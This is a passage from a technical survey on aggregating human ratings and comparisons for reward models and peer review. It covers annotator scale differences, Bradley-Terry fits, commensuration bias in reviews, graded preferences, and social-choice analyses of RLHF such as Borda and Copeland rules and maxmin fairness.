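The slope $a_j$ remains, but here it multiplies only the real difference between the answers, so an annotator with a larger slope makes fewer mistakes. With a gap of 1, an annotator with a slope of 2 prefers the better answer 88% of the time, and one with a slope of 0.5 only 62%. In the earlier model, the slope also multiplied the annotator's error, so it changed the reported numbers but not which answer the annotator picked. Comparisons therefore show how well an annotator tells good answers from bad ones, but not whether they use only the middle of a scale.

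An ordinary Bradley-Terry fit assumes both annotators have the same slope. If they label every pair equally often, the fitted gap reflects their average choice probability. True gaps of 1, 2 and 4 become about 1.1, 1.8 and 2.8, so the fit preserves the order but compresses large gaps.

Pooling can get the order wrong if annotators label different pairs. Suppose A is better than C by 1 and B is better than C by 2. An annotator with a slope of 2 compares A with C and prefers A 88% of the time. An annotator with a slope of 0.5 compares B with C and prefers B 73% of the time. The pooled fit puts A ahead of C by 2 and B ahead of C by only 1, so it wrongly ranks A above B. Assigning annotators to pairs at random prevents this, as does estimating each annotator's slope. The algebra holds for any preference data that fits the model, but it doesn't show how often these reversals occur in real datasets.

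### When scores beat rankings

Wang and Shah (2018), in *Your 2 is My 1, Your 3 is My 9*, prove that keeping only the order of each judge's scores throws away usable information, even when the judges' scales differ in unknown ways. In their simplest case, two judges each score a different item, and each may use any scoring function that gives better items higher scores. Because neither judge has compared the items, rankings can't identify the better one more reliably than a coin flip.

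On a 0–1 scale, let $y_A$ and $y_B$ be the two scores, and choose A with probability

$$\frac{1 + y_A - y_B}{2}.$$

Suppose A is the better item. A strict judge would give A 0.3 and B 0.2, while a lenient judge would give A 0.9 and B 0.7. A coin toss determines which judge scores A and which scores B.

| Who scores A | Score for A | Score for B | Chance of choosing A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict judge | 0.3 | 0.7 | 30% |
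| Lenient judge | 0.9 | 0.2 | 85% |

The rule picks the better item 57.5% of the time on average. Choosing the item with the higher score would be wrong in the first row and right in the second, which is no better than guessing.

To see that this always works, call the judges' scoring functions $g_1$ and $g_2$. Averaging over the two assignments gives

$$\frac12\cdot\frac{1+g_1(A)-g_2(B)}{2}+\frac12\cdot\frac{1+g_2(A)-g_1(B)}{2}
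=\frac12+\frac{[g_1(A)-g_1(B)]+[g_2(A)-g_2(B)]}{4}.$$

Each bracket contains only one judge's scores, so that judge's offset cancels. Each judge would score A higher than B, so both brackets are positive and the total exceeds one half.

The published rule is more general. It picks the higher-scored item with probability $(1+w(|y_A-y_B|))/2$, where $w$ is any strictly increasing function with values in $[0,1)$. The version above uses $w(x)=x$, which equals the excluded value 1 only when one score is 0 and the other is 1. The proof still holds in that case.

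Wang and Shah show that no fixed rule can guarantee better accuracy than a coin flip, so the rule must include randomness. Always choosing the higher score fails when one judge's lowest score is above the other's highest. Any other fixed rule must sometimes choose the lower-scored item, and it fails if the judges agree on what those scores mean. Taking the mean or median of many judges' scores doesn't guarantee an improvement either, since one judge's huge offset can determine the mean.

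The gain is often small. If each judge would score the items only 0.02 apart, the rule is right 51% of the time. More judges help if the rule is applied to separate pairs of judges and the majority decides. With 101 pairs like the one in the table, the majority would be right about 94% of the time. The guarantee also depends on random assignment. If the strict judge always scored A, the rule would be right only 30% of the time.

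The rule that protects against arbitrary scales is less accurate than choosing the higher score when the judges' scales are fine. In one of Wang and Shah's simulations with two perfectly calibrated judges, choosing the higher score would always have been right, while a version of the rule was right about 62% of the time. When one judge scored a full point too high, that version was right about 55% of the time.

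The result could apply to preference pairs built from different people's ratings. Instead of drawing random labels, a developer could use $(1+y_A-y_B)/2$ as a soft target in the Bradley-Terry loss, which gives the same loss on average. This application is an inference from the theorem, which Wang and Shah tested only in simulations. They had careful work such as peer review in mind, and they note that in quick crowdsourced tasks people's ratings may contradict their rankings.

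### What coarse scales lose

Scores also lose information when judges have to round their opinions. *The effect of the scale of grant scoring on ranking accuracy* (Visscher and Yengo, 2023) calculates the loss for normally distributed opinions and well-placed, evenly spaced cut-offs.

| Levels on the scale | Correlation with the unrounded opinion | Share of variance kept |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.798 | 64% |
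| 5 | 0.958 | 92% |
| 7 | 0.976 | 95% |
| 10 | 0.987 | 97% |

They conclude that grant agencies have little to gain from more than five levels, and that more assessors would help more.

ICLR 2027's switch from six rating levels to four appears more harmful. Arbuzov and colleagues estimate that it lowered the share of accepted papers that belonged in the top 32% by 1.6 to 2.2 percentage points, and that having fewer reviews per paper lowered it by another 2.5 to 3.1 points.

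Part of the loss comes from where the cut-offs fell. In the fitted model, about 57% of ratings are a 2 and only 1.5% are a 4, the top level. With these cut-offs, Visscher and Yengo's formula gives a correlation of about 0.90, compared with 0.93 for four well-placed levels.

A coarse rating scale also leaves many papers tied at the acceptance threshold. In the simulated conference, where most papers get three reviews, 21% of papers have the mean rating at which the threshold falls (two 2s and a 3, for example), and the choice among them is random. Even if rounding were the reviewers' only error, just 77.5% of accepted papers would deserve acceptance. With their other errors included, the figure is 58.5%. A more sophisticated way of combining the ratings raises it only to 58.7%, whereas unrounded scores would raise it to 61.7%.

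A reward model doesn't have to accept a fixed share of answers, so ties at a cut-off matter less. But a preference label that records only the winner reduces the difference between two answers to a two-level scale. By Visscher and Yengo's calculation, it keeps 64% of the variance in the annotator's opinion of that difference, while seven grades of preference would keep 95%. When single labels are very noisy, grading could therefore help about as much as collecting 50% more labels. This assumes that annotators grade as carefully as they pick a winner, and that they all use the grades in the same way.

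Suppose an annotator can either rate two nearly equal answers separately or just name the better one. Naming the better one gives less detail, so by the same figures it estimates the gap in quality more precisely only if its error is at least 20% smaller than the error in the difference between the ratings. That is quite possible, since *When is it Better to Compare than to Score?* (2014) found in experiments on a variety of tasks that individual ratings were often much noisier than individual comparisons. In *Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons* (2015), the better choice also depends on how noisy each kind of judgment is, so a developer would have to measure both on the task at hand.

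### Adding rankings to scores

Conferences can ask reviewers for both scores and rankings. *Integrating Rankings into Quantized Scores in Peer Review* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2022) reports that NeurIPS 2016 reviewers gave the same score to more than 30% of the pairs of papers they reviewed. Ties were even more common among the top and middle papers, where decisions are hardest. Since reviewers spend most of their time reading, ranking the papers afterwards adds little work.

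Area chairs may use such rankings differently or ignore them, so Liu and colleagues turn them into small adjustments to the scores. If reviewer $r$ gives paper $p$ the rounded score $z_{rp}$, their method finds the adjusted scores $y_{rp}$ that minimise

$$\sum_{r,p}(y_{rp}-\bar y_p)^2+\lambda\sum_{r,p}(y_{rp}-z_{rp})^2,$$

where $\bar y_p$ is the paper's mean adjusted score. No score may move by more than half a point, and each reviewer's adjusted scores must follow that reviewer's ranking. A reviewer who gave two papers a 6 but preferred the first might end up with 6.2 and 5.9.

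The first term pulls reviewers' scores towards each other, and $\lambda$ limits the pull. To choose $\lambda$, the method rounds the scores even more coarsely and checks which value best recovers the originals. On ICLR 2017 reviews, the method put about 30% fewer pairs of scores in the wrong order than the best alternative tested. Pulling scores together makes sense when they differ because of rounding, but it also changes the scores of a reviewer who has a good reason to disagree.

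Rankings might also help correct for some reviewers being stricter than others. Wang and Shi (2025), in *From Authors to Reviewers*, simulated 6,538 submissions modelled on ICML 2023. They merged the reviewers' partial rankings into one overall ranking, adjusted the submissions' average scores to match that order, and took the midpoint between the adjusted and original averages.

| Simulated reviewers | Error of plain averages | Error with reviewer rankings |
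|---|---|---|
| No offsets | 0.589 | 0.614 |
| Offsets between −2 and 2 | 0.850 | 0.752 |
| Offsets between −3 and 3 | 1.077 | 0.888 |

Rankings help when reviewers differ a lot in strictness and do slight harm when they don't. Reviewers at real conferences may differ less in strictness than the simulation suggests. Reviewer offsets spread evenly between −2 and 2 have a variance of 1.33, while the estimate for NeurIPS 2014 was 0.24 on a ten-point scale.

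The simulation also makes rankings more informative than they probably are in real reviews. It draws each reviewer's ranking from the papers' true qualities, separately from the errors in that reviewer's scores. A real reviewer who misses a flawed proof would score and rank the paper too high. Wang and Shi present the method as an illustration and didn't compare it with methods that estimate offsets directly.

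Neither study used preference data. The closest equivalent would be to have annotators rate several answers to a prompt and then rank the tied ones.

### Ratings and comparisons of the same answers

*HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2025) is the best direct test on preference data. Annotators saw the same pairs of answers as in *HelpSteer2*. They rated each answer on five-point scales, then chose one as slightly better, better or much better than the other. The researchers didn't allow ties because they wanted annotators to look harder for differences.

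The ratings and preferences mostly agreed. The difference in helpfulness ratings correlated at 0.90 with the graded preference, which isn't surprising since the same people had just given the ratings. But the comparisons captured distinctions that the five-point scale had lost. When two answers had the same helpfulness rating, annotators still consistently preferred one in 45.5% of cases.

Wang and colleagues then trained reward models from Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, an open language model. One was a regression model that predicts the helpfulness rating. The others were Bradley-Terry models, which used the strength of preference $m$ (1, 2 or 3) in different ways. With $\Delta$ for the preferred answer's score minus the other's, the losses were

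$$-\log\sigma(\Delta),\qquad -\log\sigma(\Delta-m),\qquad -m\log\sigma(\Delta).$$

The first method ignores how strong the preference is. The second requires a wider gap between the two scores when the preference is stronger. The third gives pairs with a stronger preference more weight, as if each "much better" pair appeared three times in the data. The table shows accuracy on RewardBench, a set of 2,985 pairs of answers in which one answer is treated as correct.

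| Training method | From the language model | Starting from the rating model |
|---|---|---|
| Predict the helpfulness rating | 93.0% | Not applicable |
| Bradley-Terry, winner only | 91.5% | 92.7% |
| Bradley-Terry with a margin | 91.5% | 93.0% |
| Bradley-Terry weighted by strength | 92.7% | 93.7% |

The best model trained only on comparisons did about as well as the one trained on ratings. With this many test pairs, sampling error alone is around half a percentage point, so the difference of 0.3 is too small to show which is better. This result is evidence against the view that ratings are useless because people use scales differently. Ratings may have done well partly because *HelpSteer2-Preference*, like *HelpSteer2*, keeps only the three labels that agree most, which removes some of the differences between annotators.

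Using both kinds of label gave the highest score, though only the strength-weighted version clearly improved on the rating model it started from. In early experiments, turning rating differences into preference labels worked less well than asking for preferences directly, so a developer who wants to train a Bradley-Terry model should probably collect real comparisons.

### Learning from the strength of a preference

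Margins and weights are guesses about what "much better" means. Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Preferences*, instead estimate the meaning of each grade from the data. They use ordinal regression, a standard method for ordered categories, which divides the possible score gaps into intervals. If $\zeta_k$ is the upper boundary of grade $k$, the model assumes that

$$P(\text{grade} \le k)=\sigma\big(\zeta_k-(r_A-r_B)\big).$$

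Suppose the boundaries are −1.5, −0.5, 0.5 and 1.5, and A scores 1 higher than B. The model then predicts that 38% of annotators will call A much better, 24% will call A slightly better, 20% will call it a tie, 11% will call B slightly better, and 8% will call B much better. Training adjusts the boundaries and the scores together. Ties have their own interval, so they can stay in the training data, whereas *HelpSteer2-Preference* dropped the 22% of samples whose combined preference was zero.

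Afsharrad and colleagues compared learning the boundaries with using margins, weights or soft labels, which turn "much better" into a target probability such as 95%. They trained three base models on two datasets and tested each on two benchmarks. The version with symmetric boundaries had the highest accuracy in seven of the twelve comparisons and averaged 71.1%, against 69.4% for weights, 69.1% for margins and 66.8% for soft labels. Learning the boundaries looks like a reasonable default, but at least one of the simpler methods beat it in the other five comparisons, and which one did best depended on the base model.

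The paper also compares the method with a Bradley-Terry model that ignores preference strength, using one base model. The new method made 282 errors on RewardBench, compared with 433 for Bradley-Terry. The average score gap in wrongly ranked pairs was 87% smaller, which the paper presents as evidence that the remaining errors are less serious. That doesn't follow, because reward scores have no fixed unit. Dividing every score by eight would shrink these gaps by about as much without correcting any errors, and the new method includes a penalty that keeps its boundaries, and so probably its scores, small.

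Grades bring back part of the problem that comparisons avoid, because one annotator's "much better" may be another's "slightly better", and the model uses one set of boundaries between grades for everyone. Accuracy barely changed when the researchers moved labels by one grade, even when they moved every label. However, they didn't test annotators who each had their own boundaries.

### Which answers to compare

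The choice of pairs can matter as much as how annotators label them. Sun, Shen and Ton (2025) studied this in *Rethinking Reward Modeling in Preference-based Large Language Model Alignment*, using the conference version of the simulations that compared Bradley-Terry models with classifiers. They simulated annotators with existing reward models, which chose the better answer with probability $\sigma(\beta\,\Delta r)$, where $\Delta r$ is the real gap in reward between the two answers and $\beta$ is a slope like the one that does not cancel out in comparisons.

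Researchers made pairs from ten answers to each prompt. Reward models trained on pairs of the two middle-ranked answers were often of little use for picking good answers. Pairing the best answer with the worst worked much better. Two answers drawn at random were about as close in quality as the two middle-ranked ones, which suggests that ordinary preference data contains many uninformative pairs.

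A simple calculation shows why. Suppose a reward model has to learn the weight $\theta$ of one feature, and two answers differ by $d$ on that feature. The information that one label gives about $\theta$ is

$$d^2\,\sigma(\theta d)\,\big(1-\sigma(\theta d)\big).$$

A pairwise comparison gives the most information about the weight $\theta$ when the score gap $\theta d$ is about 2.4, which means the annotator prefers the better answer 92% of the time. A pair with a gap of 0.5 gives only about 13% as much information, because the label is close to a coin flip. Very large gaps are also less useful, because nearly everyone would give the same label whatever the exact weight.

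Sun and colleagues also tried comparing answers to different prompts, which produced better reward models than comparing answers to the same prompt, especially when those answers were similar. This may not work as well with people, who might find it harder to compare a poem with a bug fix than with another poem. The simulated annotators didn't have this problem because they scored every answer on one scale. Peer reviewers face it whenever they rank different papers, so Liu and colleagues let them leave pairs unranked. A trial with human annotators would need to allow that too.

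## Judges who weigh the criteria differently

Suppose two reviewers both give a paper 4 out of 4 for novelty and 2 for soundness. One weights novelty at 80% and soundness at 20%, for an overall score of 3.6. The other reverses the weights and gets 2.4. If the paper needs a 3, one reviewer accepts it and the other rejects it, although they agree about its strengths and weaknesses. The philosopher Carole Lee calls this commensuration bias. The outcome is arbitrary because judges combine the same criteria into an overall score in different ways.

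Correcting for strictness doesn't help. If the same reviewers both give a second paper 2 for novelty and 4 for soundness, their overall scores swap. Each has now given a 3.6 and a 2.4, so their averages and spreads are identical and calibration has nothing to correct.

The AAAI conference tried to solve the problem in 2013 by telling reviewers how to combine eight criteria, each scored from 1 to 6. A paper deserved a "strong accept" if it had a 5 or 6 on any criterion and no 1 on the others. Under that rule, a clearly written paper that was weak in every other way could get the top verdict, and many reviewers ignored the instructions.

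### Learning one rule from all the reviews

*Loss Functions, Axioms, and Peer Review* (Noothigattu, Shah and Procaccia, 2018) describes that episode and proposes learning the rule from the reviews. The rule is a single function $f$ that maps criteria scores to an overall score. The only requirement is that a paper scoring at least as high as another on every criterion can't get a lower overall score. Conferences can then replace each reviewer's overall score with the one $f$ gives for that reviewer's criteria scores.

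Let $x_{ia}$ be the criteria scores that reviewer $i$ gives paper $a$, and $y_{ia}$ the overall score. The $L(p,q)$ loss of a function is

$$\left\{\sum_i\Big[\sum_a |y_{ia}-f(x_{ia})|^p\Big]^{q/p}\right\}^{1/q}.$$

The exponent $p$ controls how one reviewer's differences from $f$ add up across papers, and $q$ controls how the totals add up across reviewers. Higher values give more influence to the largest differences. With $p=q=1$, the loss is the sum of the absolute differences.

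Nobody knows the papers' true scores, so the data can't show which exponents are best. Noothigattu and colleagues instead list three properties, or axioms, that a fair method should have. To state them, they assume that everyone reviews every paper and agrees on its criteria scores, so that reviewers differ only in how they weigh the criteria.

- Consensus: if all reviewers give a paper the same overall score, the method gives it that score too.
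- Efficiency: if one paper's overall scores, sorted from low to high, are each at least as high as another's, its result is at least as high.
- Strategyproofness: no reviewer can bring the results closer to their own opinions by misreporting them.

"Loss Functions, Axioms, and Peer Review" proves that only $L(1,1)$ satisfies all three of its axioms, which are consensus, efficiency and strategyproofness. Under the paper's assumptions, $L(1,1)$ gives each submission the median of its overall scores, or the lower of the two middle scores if the number of scores is even. A reviewer whose score is below the median can change it only by reporting a score above it, which moves the median further from the score they wanted.

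Other exponents break at least one axiom. Suppose two reviewers give a paper 1 and 0. With squared differences ($p=q=2$) the result is 0.5, and the reviewer who gave the 1 can raise it to 1 by reporting a 2 instead. With $L(2,1)$, efficiency fails. Suppose three reviewers give one paper 2, 0 and 0, and give another 0, 1 and 0. Efficiency requires the first paper to do at least as well as the second, but the first gets 0.25 and the second gets 0.30.

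Noothigattu and colleagues applied $L(1,1)$ to 9,197 reviews from IJCAI 2017. Its selections would have overlapped by 79.2% with the papers the conference accepted, replacing about 135 of the 649. The real decisions also reflected discussion and the judgment of senior reviewers, so this difference doesn't measure commensuration bias.

### The price of using a median

Barceló, Duarte and colleagues (2022) object in *No Agreement Without Loss* that the median can fail to reflect clear majority agreement. Suppose three reviewers score one paper 3, 1 and 4, and another 2, 3 and 9, respectively. Two of the three prefer the second paper, one of them by five points, yet both papers have a median of 3.

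Barceló and colleagues propose a stricter form of efficiency called consistency. If one paper's sorted scores are at least as high as another's at every position and higher at one or more, its result must be higher too. The mean is consistent, but the median isn't. They also prove that a method satisfying consensus and consistency can't be strategyproof if its results vary continuously with the scores. A conference therefore has to choose between protection from manipulation and a result that responds to every score.

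They also object to the assumption that reviewers agree on the criteria scores. Without it, the three axioms as originally stated fail for every $p$ and $q$ they consider. A tiny change in one criteria score can also make a paper's result jump, because $f$ must be increasing across all reviews and a small change can create or remove a conflict between two reviewers' scores. Review forms allow only whole numbers, but a one-point change could have the same effect.

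AAAI used the method in 2022 to identify reviews with large commensuration bias. This is safer than using it to replace scores, because a person can check whether the reviewer had a good reason.

### Why simple weights can mislead

A weighted sum of the criteria would be easier to understand than an arbitrary increasing function, but Kitch and Shah (2026), in *Learning What Evaluators Value*, show that its weights can be misleading. Suppose two criteria are each either met (1) or not (0), and reviewers accept a paper only if it meets both, so the criteria matter equally. If we fit the weighted sum $a_1x_1+a_2x_2$ to 50 papers that meet both, 40 that meet only the first and 10 that meet only the second, the best-fitting weights are about 0.17 and 0.69. The second criterion looks four times as important only because fewer papers met it alone.

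Kitch and Shah also prove that in the worst case, for some increasing functions, even models with interactions between criteria have an error comparable to guessing. On hotel ratings from Tripadvisor, their more flexible method predicted overall ratings with only 8 to 12% less squared error than a weighted sum. Most of the remaining error was variation that no increasing function of the criteria could explain. The method removed 54 to 69% of the error that a better function could remove. A weighted sum may therefore be good enough for predicting ratings but poor for learning what people value.

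Their method fits an increasing function $f$ and a weighted sum $g$ together, by minimising

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}\big(f(x_j)-y_j\big)^2+\frac{\lambda}{|\mathcal X|}\sum_{x\in\mathcal X}\big(f(x)-g(x)\big)^2.$$

The first sum runs over the $N$ reviews and measures how well $f$ fits them. The second runs over the set $\mathcal X$ of distinct combinations of criteria scores and penalises $f$ for departing from a weighted sum. With $\lambda=0$, $f$ can be any increasing function, and as $\lambda$ grows it approaches a weighted sum. To choose $\lambda$, the method fits $f$ to three quarters of the reviews using different values and keeps the one that best predicts the rest. It then refits $f$ to all the reviews. For combinations that no reviewer gave, it sets $f$ to the midpoint of the range of values that keep it increasing.

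### The estimate for ICLR 2026

Kitch and Shah applied this to 75,859 reviews from ICLR 2026, in which reviewers scored presentation, soundness and contribution from 1 to 4 and the whole paper from 0 to 10 in steps of 2. The method selected $\lambda=0$, and a pure weighted sum gave the worst predictions of any option. Contribution accounted for 47% of what the criteria could predict. A one-point improvement on any criterion raised the overall rating by about 0.4 points when the other criteria were weak (1 or 2), but by about 1.2 when they were strong (3 or 4). Reviewers apparently gave little credit for one strength in an otherwise weak paper.

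They measure a review's commensuration bias as the distance between its overall rating and the one $f$ gives for the same criteria scores. The average distance was 0.9 points. To see the effect on decisions, they simulated a conference that accepts the 29% of papers with the highest mean ratings, then replaced every rating with the value from $f$. Nearly 16% of decisions changed, so previously rejected papers took the places of about 28% of the accepted ones.

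Kitch and Shah point out that real area chairs don't follow a strict cut-off, and that reviewers may have valid reasons to depart from $f$. There are two further reasons to think 16% overstates the effect of different weightings. Ratings come in steps of 2 but the values from $f$ don't, so replacing ratings with those values also removes rounding. Rounding alone could move a rating by 0.5 points on average, and removing it would separate many papers that had been tied at the cut-off. The distance from $f$ also includes chance error in the overall rating. A better test would be whether the same reviewer departs from $f$ in the same way on several papers, for example by repeatedly favouring novel but shaky work. With about four papers per reviewer, this would be hard to establish.

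### Reward models with several attributes

Developers of reward models need a similar rule when they rate several attributes of each answer (five in *HelpSteer2*) or score answers against a written rubric. They can set the weights by hand, as AAAI's chairs did, or learn them from overall preferences. If annotators only pick the better answer, each applies their own weights, and nobody records them.

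Comparing two answers cancels a judge's offset, but the result still depends on how the judge weighs the criteria. Suppose A beats B by 2 points on helpfulness and loses by 1 on safety, and the Bradley-Terry model applies to each annotator's weighted total. An annotator who gives helpfulness 80% of the weight and safety 20% sees A ahead by 1.4 and picks it 80% of the time. An annotator with the opposite weights sees B ahead by 0.4 and picks A 40% of the time. Pooling their labels gives A a 60% win rate, which doesn't match either annotator's preferences.

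Developers could borrow the peer review remedy by collecting attribute ratings along with overall judgments and fitting a single increasing function from the ratings to the judgments. Neither Noothigattu and colleagues nor Kitch and Shah tested this on preference data. An increasing function wouldn't suit attributes such as verbosity, which aren't better in larger amounts. Long rubrics would also need much more data. Three criteria with four levels each have 64 possible combinations of ratings, and ten have more than a million. Kitch and Shah's upper bound on the error shrinks roughly as $N^{-1/d}$ for $N$ reviews and $d$ criteria, so halving the bound takes 8 times as many reviews with three criteria and about 1,000 times as many with ten.

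There is some evidence that people also weigh criteria differently when they judge shorter texts. In *Peer Reviews of Peer Reviews*, Goldberg, Stelmakh and colleagues (2023) had participants at NeurIPS 2022 score the quality of reviews on four criteria and overall. Participants varied in how they combined the criteria about as much as reviewers do when they judge papers. Any learned rule for combining criteria also inherits errors in the criteria scores. When the researchers padded reviews with useless text, coverage scores rose by 0.83 on a five-point scale.

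An AI judge could apply the same weights every time, but those weights may differ from the ones people use. Kitch and Shah compared human reviews of ICLR 2024 papers with reviews by two older language models, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70b. GPT-4o's overall ratings followed from its criteria scores much more consistently than the human reviewers' did, with about a quarter as much unexplained variance. Its rule for combining the scores still differed from the human rule by about 1 point on a ten-point scale, and Llama's differed by about 2.3 points. Some of that difference may come from combinations of scores that the models rarely gave.

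### Who sets the weights

Replacing individual judgments with one function makes sense if everyone should apply the same standard, which a conference can reasonably ask of its reviewers. It is harder to justify when a user who cares most about caution gets the trade-off preferred by whoever supplied the most labels. Noothigattu and colleagues suggest learning separate functions for sub-communities, such as theoretical and applied researchers, but leave open how to compute them efficiently.

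*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) provides the closest evidence from preference data. The researchers used HH-RLHF, a dataset with separate comparisons for helpfulness and harmlessness. An ordinary reward model is not given the criterion behind each label. They trained one such model on each half of the data and one on both, then tested the models on pairs of a safe answer and a "jailbroken" one, in which a trick prompt had got a chatbot to respond harmfully.

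| Training labels | Preferred the jailbroken answer | Accuracy on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Harmlessness only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Both, ordinary reward model | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Both, cautious distributional model | 13.4% | 66.2% |

The ordinary model trained on both sets ended up with a compromise that nobody had explicitly chosen. The last row shows a distributional reward model, like the one in *Diverging Preferences*, that ranks answers by a score near the bottom of their spread. This nearly halved how often the model preferred jailbroken answers, but lowered its accuracy on helpfulness by two percentage points. It works here because a helpful but harmful answer has a wide spread. Elsewhere, the same ranking method would penalise any answer that divides people, including one that a minority badly needs.

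### Pooled preferences as an election

Even when annotators have settled views about whole answers, combining those views requires a rule. Social choice theory, the mathematical study of voting, covers such rules. Suppose 55% of annotators rank three answers A > B > C and 45% rank them B > C > A.

| Comparison | Share preferring the first answer |
|---|---|
| A against B | 55% |
| A against C | 55% |
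| B against C | 100% |

A majority prefers A to each of the other answers, which makes it the Condorcet winner. The Borda count, which scores each answer by its average share of wins against the others, ranks B first with 72.5%, followed by A with 55% and C with 22.5%. B scores highest because everyone prefers it to C.

If annotators compare all three pairs equally often, a pooled Bradley-Terry fit also puts B first. It places B 0.53 above A, and A 0.99 above C. The model therefore predicts that 63% of people prefer B to A, when only 45% do.

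Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that this always happens under ideal conditions, namely unlimited data, evenly chosen pairs and a separate score for every answer. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, give a short proof and trace its key equation back to 1929. At the minimum of the Bradley-Terry loss, each answer $y$ satisfies

$$\sum_{z\neq y}\sigma\big(r(y)-r(z)\big)=\sum_{z\neq y}P(y\succ z),$$

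where $P(y \succ z)$ is the share of people who prefer $y$ to $z$. The right-hand side is the Borda count, up to a constant factor. If we add $\sigma(0)=\tfrac12$ for the comparison of $y$ with itself to both sides, the left-hand side becomes the same increasing function of $r(y)$ for every answer. A higher Borda count therefore means a higher reward.

One argument for B is that nobody ranks it last, whereas 45% of people rank A last. Halpern and colleagues explain that the Borda count favours answers with broad support over divisive ones, which critics say rewards blandness. The developer should at least know that this result comes from the training loss. The developer can also reverse it unintentionally by taking a majority vote on each pair before training, because A then wins both of its comparisons and comes first. Halpern and colleagues identify this as a different voting rule, Copeland's,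 which ranks answers by how many pairwise majority votes they win.

Further training can turn a narrow lead in reward into near certainty. With the usual penalty for drifting from the original model, the best policy multiplies an answer's original probability by $e^{r/\tau}$, up to normalization. If A and B start out equally likely and $\tau=0.1$, B's lead of 0.53 makes it about 200 times as likely as A.

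### Ways the Borda count can go wrong

The result depends on which other answers are in the comparison. With only A and B, A wins by 55% to 45%. Adding C, which could be a slightly worse paraphrase of B, puts B first. Language models often produce several versions of the same answer, so this problem could easily arise in practice. Halpern and colleagues describe a correction that gives less weight to answers that closely resemble others. But its guarantee assumes that people are split almost evenly between near-copies. In the example everyone prefers B to C, and B would still come first if B and C each had half of A's weight.

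Annotators can also gain by misreporting their rankings. If A's supporters falsely rank C above B, the Borda counts become 55% for A, 50% for C and 45% for B, so A wins.

The rule ignores how much people care. Siththaranjan and colleagues give the example of a college admissions chatbot whose users are mostly well off. Suppose 80% of them would rather not read about a grant for low-income students and lose 1 unit of benefit each if they do, while the other 20% gain 10 each. Including the information raises the average benefit by 1.2 per person, but it loses 80% of comparisons. The researchers prove that no method can always recover average benefit from comparisons alone. Pooled preferences do rank answers correctly by average benefit if individual differences follow the same distribution for every answer. The grant example doesn't meet this condition because only one answer matters greatly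 to a minority.

### Asking for guarantees

*Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (Ge, Halpern and colleagues, 2024) tests reward learning against two axioms. Pareto optimality requires that if everyone prefers one answer to another, the reward model scores it higher. Pairwise majority consistency requires the model to rank every pair of answers as the majority does, if some possible reward function can.

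An unrestricted Bradley-Terry fit already fails the second axiom, as the example shows. Ge and colleagues prove that both axioms can fail when the reward is a weighted sum of fixed features, as it is when developers train only the last layer of a language model. The same weights apply to every comparison, so the fit may misrank a pair on which all judges agree if that improves its fit to many other pairs. The proof covers a broad family of losses, but it uses specially constructed cases and doesn't show how often real reward models make such mistakes.

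Ge and colleagues also adapt Copeland's rule into a voting rule that satisfies both axioms for this kind of reward and never contradicts a unanimous preference. A more practical algorithm in *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (2026) had fewer violations than a linear Bradley-Terry model on synthetic and real preference data, though extending it to non-linear reward models remains an open problem. *Differential Voting* (2026) instead builds training losses that imitate particular voting rules, so developers can choose a rule deliberately.

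Majority preferences can form a cycle. If three equal groups rank A > B > C, B > C > A and C > A > B, two thirds prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A. No set of scores can reproduce all three preferences. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) cites a result that such cycles become almost certain as the number of annotators grows, but this can't hold for every population. In the 55–45 example, more annotators would only make it clearer that A beats B and B beats C.

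The same paper cites a more reassuring result, that RLHF does follow majorities when each comparison has a single annotator. But a single label is always the majority of the labels on its pair, so agreeing with it may tell us little about what most people want.

Nash learning from human feedback handles cycles by giving up on a single score. It looks for a policy whose answers no other policy's answers would beat in a majority of comparisons. In a cycle it mixes several answers, and in the 55–45 example it always gives A. Halpern and colleagues report that, without penalties for drifting, its worst-case average benefit is the best any rule can guarantee from anonymous Bradley-Terry comparisons when people respond sharply to differences in quality. That benefit is at least about twice the worst case for ordinary reward learning. The guarantee covers only the average, and the 45% in the example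 still get their last choice every time.

Sometimes the voting rule matters less than how it breaks ties. In the Malaysian study by Chua and colleagues, each prompt had three answers, and the one accepted by the most people won. The answer in the first position won on 57 prompts, the second on 36 and the third on 14, even though majorities accepted the three about equally often, on 79, 80 and 73 prompts. Tie-breaking could explain nearly all of the gap in wins. If people accepted every answer with the same 65% probability and ties went to the earlier position, the expected wins would be about 56, 31 and 19.

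### Rewards for different groups

A developer can train a separate reward model for each group of annotators instead of choosing one winner. Halpern and colleagues describe ways to form these groups, using demographics or patterns in people's choices. The system can then show several answers, let users pick the reward model that suits them, or choose a reward model at random. In the example, one reward model would score A higher and the other would score B higher, and neither group would have to accept the other's ranking.

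Dividing 30,000 labels equally among five groups leaves 6,000 each, which makes random errors in each group's estimates about 2.2 times as large. Shrinkage would help, but it would again pull small groups' estimates towards the majority's. Demographic groups may be a poor guide to what an individual wants, and groups inferred from choices need several labels per person. Personalising the reward for each user avoids fixed groups, but Halpern and colleagues warn that it can narrow what people see and reinforce views they already hold.

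Another option keeps one policy but protects the worst-off group. If $r_g$ is the reward for group $g$, the developer chooses the policy that maximises

$$\min_g\,\mathbb{E}\big[r_g(x,y)\big].$$

Methods such as MaxMin-RLHF maximize the reward of the group that fares worst. This prevents a majority from outvoting everyone else, but it can let a very small group with extreme preferences determine the result. It also requires comparing rewards between groups, which Bradley-Terry scores don't support. Suppose group 1 scores A at 2 and B at 1, and group 2 scores A at 0 and B at 1. The lowest score is 0 for A and 1 for B, so the rule picks B. Adding 5 to both of group 2's scores fits its comparisons equally well, but the lowest scores are then 2 for A and 1 for B, so the rule picks A.

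Fairness between groups therefore needs information that ordinary preference data lacks. Suppose one answer is worth 2 to everyone, and another is worth 3 to half the population and 1 to the rest. The averages are equal, but a developer who wants to avoid leaving anyone badly off should choose the first. Halpern and colleagues report that one comparison per annotator isn't enough to tell which of two answers such a developer should prefer, because an indifferent population and an evenly divided one produce the same labels. Two per annotator are enough in theory, under fairly mild assumptions about how preferences vary, provided the developer records which labels came from the same person.

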